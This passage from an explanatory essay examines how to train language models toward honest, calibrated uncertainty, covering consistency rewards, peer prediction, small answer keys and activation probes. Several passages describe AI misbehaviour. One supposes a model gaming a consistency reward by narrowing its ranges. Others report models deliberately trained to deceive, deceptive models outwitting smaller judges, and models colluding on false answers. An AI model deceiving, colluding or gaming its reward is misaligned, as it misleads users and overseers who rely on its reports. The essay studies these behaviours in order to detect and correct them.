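The model's estimates are consistent with each other. Dividing pianos by years gives tunings, and dividing tunings by 750 gives tuners. But the estimate of pianos is three times too high, and the estimates of tunings and tuners are six times too high. These estimates would still earn the full consistency reward, and so would any others the model got by multiplying pianos, tunings and tuners by the same number.

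A consistency check can still expose false precision. The four uncertain guesses behind the estimate of 120 tuners support a range of 30 to 480, so a model that made those guesses and then gave a range of 115 to 125 would contradict itself. But a model rewarded for consistency could remove the contradiction by narrowing the ranges for the inputs instead of widening the range for the total. The trainer would need some outside check on the inputs to prevent that.

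### Scoring models against each other

Peer prediction scores an answer by how much it helps predict what others will say. It comes from economics, where researchers use it to encourage honest answers to questions they can't check. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. A separate model, called the expert, predicts one participant's answer, A, before and after seeing another participant's answer, B. The participant who gave B earns

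ln P(A given B) − ln P(A).

If seeing B raises the expert's probability for A from 0.2 to 0.5, the score is ln 2.5, or about 0.92. An answer that leaves the expert's probability unchanged scores 0.

Qiu and colleagues build on an earlier proof that honesty is an equilibrium if all the models start with the same beliefs about how their answers are related. In this equilibrium, no model can expect to gain by lying while the others are honest. They show that a weaker version of this result holds for models with different starting beliefs, provided there are enough participants and experts.

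In the main training experiment, the researchers first taught Llama 3.1 (8B) to give deceptive answers, then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert model used for scoring had only 135 million parameters. Training on the opinions of a judge model with 7 billion parameters worked less well. Peer prediction also identified dishonest answers from models more than 100 times the expert's size. Ordinary judge models did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size.

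These results show that the method can undo deliberately trained dishonesty, but not that it makes an ordinary model more honest. The same training had little effect on a Llama model that had not first been trained to deceive, and the training experiment measured accuracy, not calibration or the width of ranges.

The proof also concerns whether models report their beliefs honestly, and those beliefs can be wrong. Suppose several models sincerely believe that Chicago has about 300 piano tuners, and the true number is 60. If one model's answer raises the probability the expert assigns to another model's answer from 0.1 to 0.8, the first model scores ln 8, or about 2.1. The score is high because the models share an error. Qiu and colleagues also leave open the problem of collusion, in which models coordinate on a false answer.

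### How much a small answer key can repair

The table compares what two replies to the piano tuner question would probably earn if the model gave them every time.

| Signal | "137 tuners" | "30 to 480 tuners" |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Full reward | Full reward |
| Judge that dislikes hedging | High | Low |
| Conservative judge | Low | Low, unless trained on ranges |
| Base model's probabilities for the number | Low if stated as certain | High if the base model is similarly unsure |
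| Consistency | Full reward if related figures fit | Full reward if related ranges fit |
| Peer prediction | High if it helps predict other models' answers | Untested |

Of these training signals, only the base model's probabilities directly favor an honest range, and only to the extent that the base model's uncertainty is justified. Consistency can support honest ranges if something else keeps the inputs honest. Votes and ordinary judges reward plausible answers, while conservative judges mostly reward leaving things out.

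A few known answers can make these signals much safer. Wang, Lu and colleagues used true answers for 20% of their training questions. Their method keeps the majority votes that look reliable, uses true answers for the questions where a correction should matter most, and drops the rest. It consistently beat majority voting alone and came much closer to the results of training with a full answer key.

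The choice of questions matters because replacing a wrong majority answer with the true one changes training more in some cases than in others. Suppose five of eight replies give the same wrong answer. If the other three are right, the true answer reverses the training signal, a change the researchers measure as 5.7. If the other three are also wrong, the true answer only cancels the signal, and the change is 2.8. In their preliminary tests, training still collapsed when they used the same budget to correct randomly chosen questions and kept the majority votes as answers to the rest. When they corrected the questions with the largest changes and ignored the rest, the model still made strong gains. A trainer with few known answers may therefore do better to give no reward on the other questions than to reward guesses about them.

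If a model's estimates have to be consistent with each other, a single known answer can correct several of them. If the trainer knows that Chicago has 60,000 pianos, the model in the earlier example has to lower its estimates to 30,000 tunings and 40 tuners. Its estimate of tuners is then twice the supposed true value instead of six times. The remaining error comes from the time between tunings, which the known answer doesn't correct.

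Calibration needs a larger set of known answers, but not a huge one. If a model's 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time, a test on 100 questions will typically give a figure within about 5 points of 60%. The trainer can then see that the ranges are too narrow and could widen them all. But 100 questions spread over 20 subjects leave only five for each, too few to show which subjects need the most widening. A small answer key is therefore much better for correcting overall confidence than for teaching discrimination.

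The correction also has to be fitted to answers from similar questions. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted their judge's probabilities to maths answers of mixed difficulty, and the fit failed on hard maths. Using 100 labelled answers from the subject being judged reduced the judge's ECE from 0.142 to 0.090 in programming and from 0.088 to 0.075 in graduate-level science. For piano tuners, the closest available answers might be counts of electricians or locksmiths. A model has probably read more about those trades because they have been counted, so ranges wide enough for electricians could still be too narrow for piano tuners.

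## Whether models hold one general signal of doubt

Training on estimation questions would be more likely to carry over to other tasks if a language model had one internal signal of doubt that worked the same way on every subject. Practice at estimating the number of piano tuners in a city would then only have to connect that signal to the model's words, and the same connection would work for questions about medicine or law. If the model represents doubt differently for each subject, training would have to build each connection separately.

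### How a probe works

As a model processes text, each of its layers represents each piece of text as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads those numbers and leaves the model unchanged. To build one, a researcher asks the model many questions, saves the activations at a chosen point, and uses an answer key to mark each answer right or wrong. The usual probe then calculates

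probability of being right = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the list of activations, w gives each of them a weight, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training finds the w and b that best predict the marks. To look for a general signal, the researcher then applies the same w and b to another subject.

Moving the probe to a new subject can fail in two ways. If the new subject encodes doubt differently, the weights rank the answers badly and AUROC falls. The probe may also rank the answers correctly but give the wrong probabilities. For example, if a certain value of w · h goes with 70% accuracy on trivia but only 20% on harder questions, a probe fitted to trivia would give 70% where 20% was right.

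### Doubt that models do not state

Probes often give better confidence estimates than the ones models state. Xi and colleagues fitted a probe to 10,000 trivia questions, then used its scores to retrain a model's stated confidence. The table compares the probe's estimates with the confidence Qwen3-14B originally stated.

| Questions | Accuracy | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
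| TriviaQA (same source as the training questions) | 73% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 27% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| Natural Questions | 44% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA | 7% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

The probe also separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did. On EntityQuestions, for example, its AUROC was 0.91, compared with 0.81. However, all four tests consist of factual questions, so they show transfer only between similar tasks.

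Forecasts are closer to estimation. Sarfati and colleagues probed the activations of Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained to forecast news events. When the model stated 93% confidence, it was right 70% of the time. The probe cut expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.093 to 0.044, but its AUROC was 0.756, against 0.758 for the stated probabilities. The probe therefore improved calibration but not ranking, and a simple correction to the stated probabilities might have done as much.

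Two general models with no such forecasting training gave a different result. On GLM-4.5-Air, the probe had an AUROC of 0.783, compared with 0.691 for stated confidence. The advantage remained after the researchers removed replies whose reasoning had revealed a probability. On the smaller GLM-4.7-Flash, the remaining advantage could have been due to chance. Perhaps forecasting training had taught Eternis-Forecaster to express its internal ranking in its stated confidence, but the models differ in too many ways to be sure.

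In the same experiments, the researchers also found influences on the forecast that did not appear in the written reasoning. They removed news articles from the forecaster's prompt one at a time. In 460 cases, this moved the stated forecast by more than 5 percentage points, but in 107 of those the written reasoning changed no more than it would by chance. In 78.5% of those 107 cases, the probe's output still moved in the same direction as the forecast.

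### Evidence that the signal carries over

The strongest evidence of transfer between different kinds of task comes from *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on maths with a correctness-only reward and saved its activations during training. They used these activations to train a companion calibrator, a small network that estimates whether a reply is right, and then tested it on five sets of factual questions.

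Its best-calibrated version had an ECE of 0.104 on the factual questions, compared with 0.612 for the model's stated confidence. The model answered 64% of the maths questions correctly and 31% of the factual ones. Stating 64% for every factual answer would have given an ECE of 0.33, so the calibrator had adjusted to the harder questions. Stating 31% would have given 0.12, but nobody could have known that figure in advance.

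Discrimination carried over less well. The best AUROC fell from 0.896 on maths to 0.726 on facts. This is hardly better than the 0.717 from the average probability the model gave its own words, a measure that needs no training. Ni and colleagues also report transfer between models, but these were differently trained versions of Qwen3-8B. The calibrator worked well across stages of the same training run, but less consistently on versions trained with the original calibration reward. The calibrator also leaves the model's stated confidence unchanged.

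Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, tested transfer on agents, models that plan and use tools over several steps. They trained a calibrator on seven datasets and tested it on an eighth, GAIA, whose tasks require planning and tools. The calibrator's ECE was 0.118, better than the 0.142 of one trained on GAIA itself. But its AUROC was lower (0.647 against 0.686), and its Brier score of 0.245 was barely better than the 0.25 from always stating 50%. The calibrator uses about 30 statistics, nearly all of them about the probabilities the model gave its own words, so the result is only indirect evidence about activations.

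### Evidence that it does not

Kale (2027), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, found no stable transfer between domains. The study tested five open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on nine datasets, three each for factual recall, logic and maths. An ordinary probe used the model's activations from before it began to answer. A "distilled" predictor used the same activations but was trained to reproduce the scores of another probe, applied after the model had answered.

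Within a domain, the distilled predictor transferred better than the ordinary probe. With 500 training examples, its ECE on a new dataset was 0.25 to 0.31, depending on the model, compared with 0.29 to 0.34 for the probe. Between domains, both had an ECE between 0.55 and 0.63, and neither more examples nor distillation consistently lowered it. Kale therefore claims transfer only between datasets that need similar reasoning.

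An ECE near 0.6 is much worse than the probes would have scored by stating 50% every time. That would have given an ECE of at most 0.15, because Kale balanced the questions so that neither right nor wrong answers exceeded 65%. The probes must have given extreme probabilities, ranked wrong answers above right ones, or both. Kale reports no AUROC for these tests, so the probes might still have ranked the answers correctly.

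Differences in method could explain much of the disagreement.

| Study | What the classifier reads | Training material | Test | ECE | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ni and colleagues | Activations from the whole reply | Replies to a pool of about 40,000 maths problems | Factual questions | 0.104 | 0.726 |
| Zhang, Xiong and Wu | Word probabilities from every step | Seven datasets | Agent tasks | 0.118 | 0.647 |
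| Kale | Activations before the answer | 25 to 500 questions | Another domain | 0.55–0.63 | Not reported |

A probe with up to 128 weights, trained on at most 500 examples as in Kale's experiment, can easily become overconfident outside its training subject. The variety of the training material matters too. When Ni and colleagues trained the same kind of calibrator only on answers from the finished model, ECE on the factual questions rose to 0.176.

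In other experiments, confidence scores still tended to rank correct answers above wrong ones on a new task, but they no longer matched actual accuracy. Xi and colleagues found this when they applied their trivia probe to maths. Zhang, Xiong and Wu trained a calibrator on multiple-choice questions and applied it to a much harder exam. Its AUROC of 0.645 matched that of a calibrator trained on the exam. Its ECE was 0.504, compared with 0.031 for the exam-trained calibrator, so ECE alone would have suggested that nothing had transferred.

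The ranking can also fail. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a probe trained on common misconceptions had an AUROC of 0.18 to 0.47 on a test of hallucinations, which is worse than chance. A probe fitted to that test reached 0.99, so the information was present, but in a different form. Training one probe on several datasets at once improved transfer to science and common-sense questions by 0.23 to 0.42 in three models.

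The results also vary by model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) measured how far probes beat always guessing the more common outcome. Probes for a Llama model beat that baseline by 18.9 percentage points on their own datasets and by 15.2 on others. Probes for a Gemma and a Qwen model lost their whole advantage on other datasets. These results fit a signal that is partly shared in some models better than a universal one. Running both designs on the same models and reporting both measures would be a fairer test.

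### What a shared signal might track

Even a signal that transfers may not track correctness. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, asked four models to judge their own answers to maths problems and questions about film actors. The models usually endorsed right answers and rejected wrong ones, so a probe could learn either correctness or endorsement. To separate the two, Lu compared wrong answers that a model confidently endorsed with right answers that it confidently rejected.

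A simple probe trained only on correctness in one subject and tested on the other scored the endorsed wrong answer above the rejected right one in 57% to 87% of pairs. Lu then split the probe into a part associated with endorsement and a part associated with correctness. In the new subject, the endorsement part still tracked endorsement for all four models, but the correctness part ranked right answers above wrong ones in only 17% to 44% of pairs. Lu selected these conflicts between endorsement and correctness for the test, so they may be rare in ordinary use.

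A model that reported this signal would faithfully report its own assessment, but that assessment could be wrong. If the model firmly endorsed an estimate of 300 piano tuners when there were 60, the signal would not reveal the error. Xi and colleagues found the same weakness in their probe when they asked multiple-choice questions with the options in four different orders. When the model chose the same wrong answer every time, the probe still gave that answer an average 67% chance of being right.

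A probe may also succeed by recognising hard questions. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 (70B) to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly. Its predictions were right 77.6% of the time, and those of a Qwen model trained to predict Llama's results were right 78.2% of the time, so Llama's access to its own activations gave it no advantage. Xi and colleagues' probe had an AUROC of only 0.65 when it compared Qwen3-14B's answers to the same question, so most of its success also came from telling questions apart.

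A model's activations also carry some information beyond how hard a question is. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that activations early in the reasoning added little to a measure of difficulty when comparing different questions, but still helped to separate two answers to the same question. Knowing which questions are hard would help a model choose how wide to make the range for an estimate, but would not show which factor in the calculation was weakest.

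### Missing doubt and unreported doubt

A model can sound too confident because it has no usable internal signal of doubt on a task, or because its words do not reflect the signal it has. In the piano tuner calculation, the model's activations might distinguish the well-known population figure from the guess about tuning frequency, even if its reply presents both as facts. Training that scores stated uncertainty could then teach the model to express that difference. If the activations do not distinguish the two numbers, the same training could only teach the model to be equally cautious about both.

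Xi and colleagues' retraining experiment supports this distinction. They compared three sources for the confidence numbers in the training examples and tested the retrained models on factual questions from outside the training set.

| Confidence numbers in the training examples | ECE |
|---|---|
| The model's original numbers | 0.522 |
| The model's measured success rate on each question | 0.227 |
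| The probe's score | 0.113 |

Although the measured success rates were more accurate labels, training on them produced a worse calibrated model. Xi and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to report what its activations encode, but has to memorise any other variation in accuracy question by question. Practice in reporting doubt can therefore help a model express doubt it already encodes, but can't supply a signal that is missing. Enough training on one subject might create a signal for that subject by teaching the model about it, much as the art history lecture improved students' discrimination, but that knowledge would not help with unrelated estimates.

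Before training a model, a trainer could check it for doubt that it doesn't report. The trainer could use estimation questions with known answers and train a probe on the model's activations to predict how many powers of ten each estimate is off by. The experiments above all marked answers as right or wrong, so they don't show whether activations hold this information. Even if the probe failed, the signal might exist in a form that a simple classifier cannot read.

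### Whether the model uses the signal

A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain information about correctness. But the probe learned how to combine those activations from the researcher's answer key, and the model might never combine them that way. Rare names, for example, could leave traces in the activations that predict errors without affecting the model's answers or the confidence it states. To show that the model uses a signal, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

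*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) examined Gemma 3 (27B) at the line break just after its answer, where earlier work had found activations that affect stated confidence. When asked to check its answers to trivia questions, the model accepted 68% of its wrong ones. A probe at the line break predicted with an AUROC of 0.96 which wrong answers the model would reject. Stated confidence predicted this with an AUROC of 0.74, so it conveyed only part of the signal.

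The researchers then corrupted the information about the answer, which disrupted error detection. When they restored the activations at the line break, error detection recovered, which is good evidence that the model uses those activations. Probes at several later positions predicted the model's verdicts about as well, but interventions showed that the activations there played no causal role. Kumaran and colleagues reproduced their main findings on Qwen 2.5 (7B) and on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, but they did not test numerical estimates.
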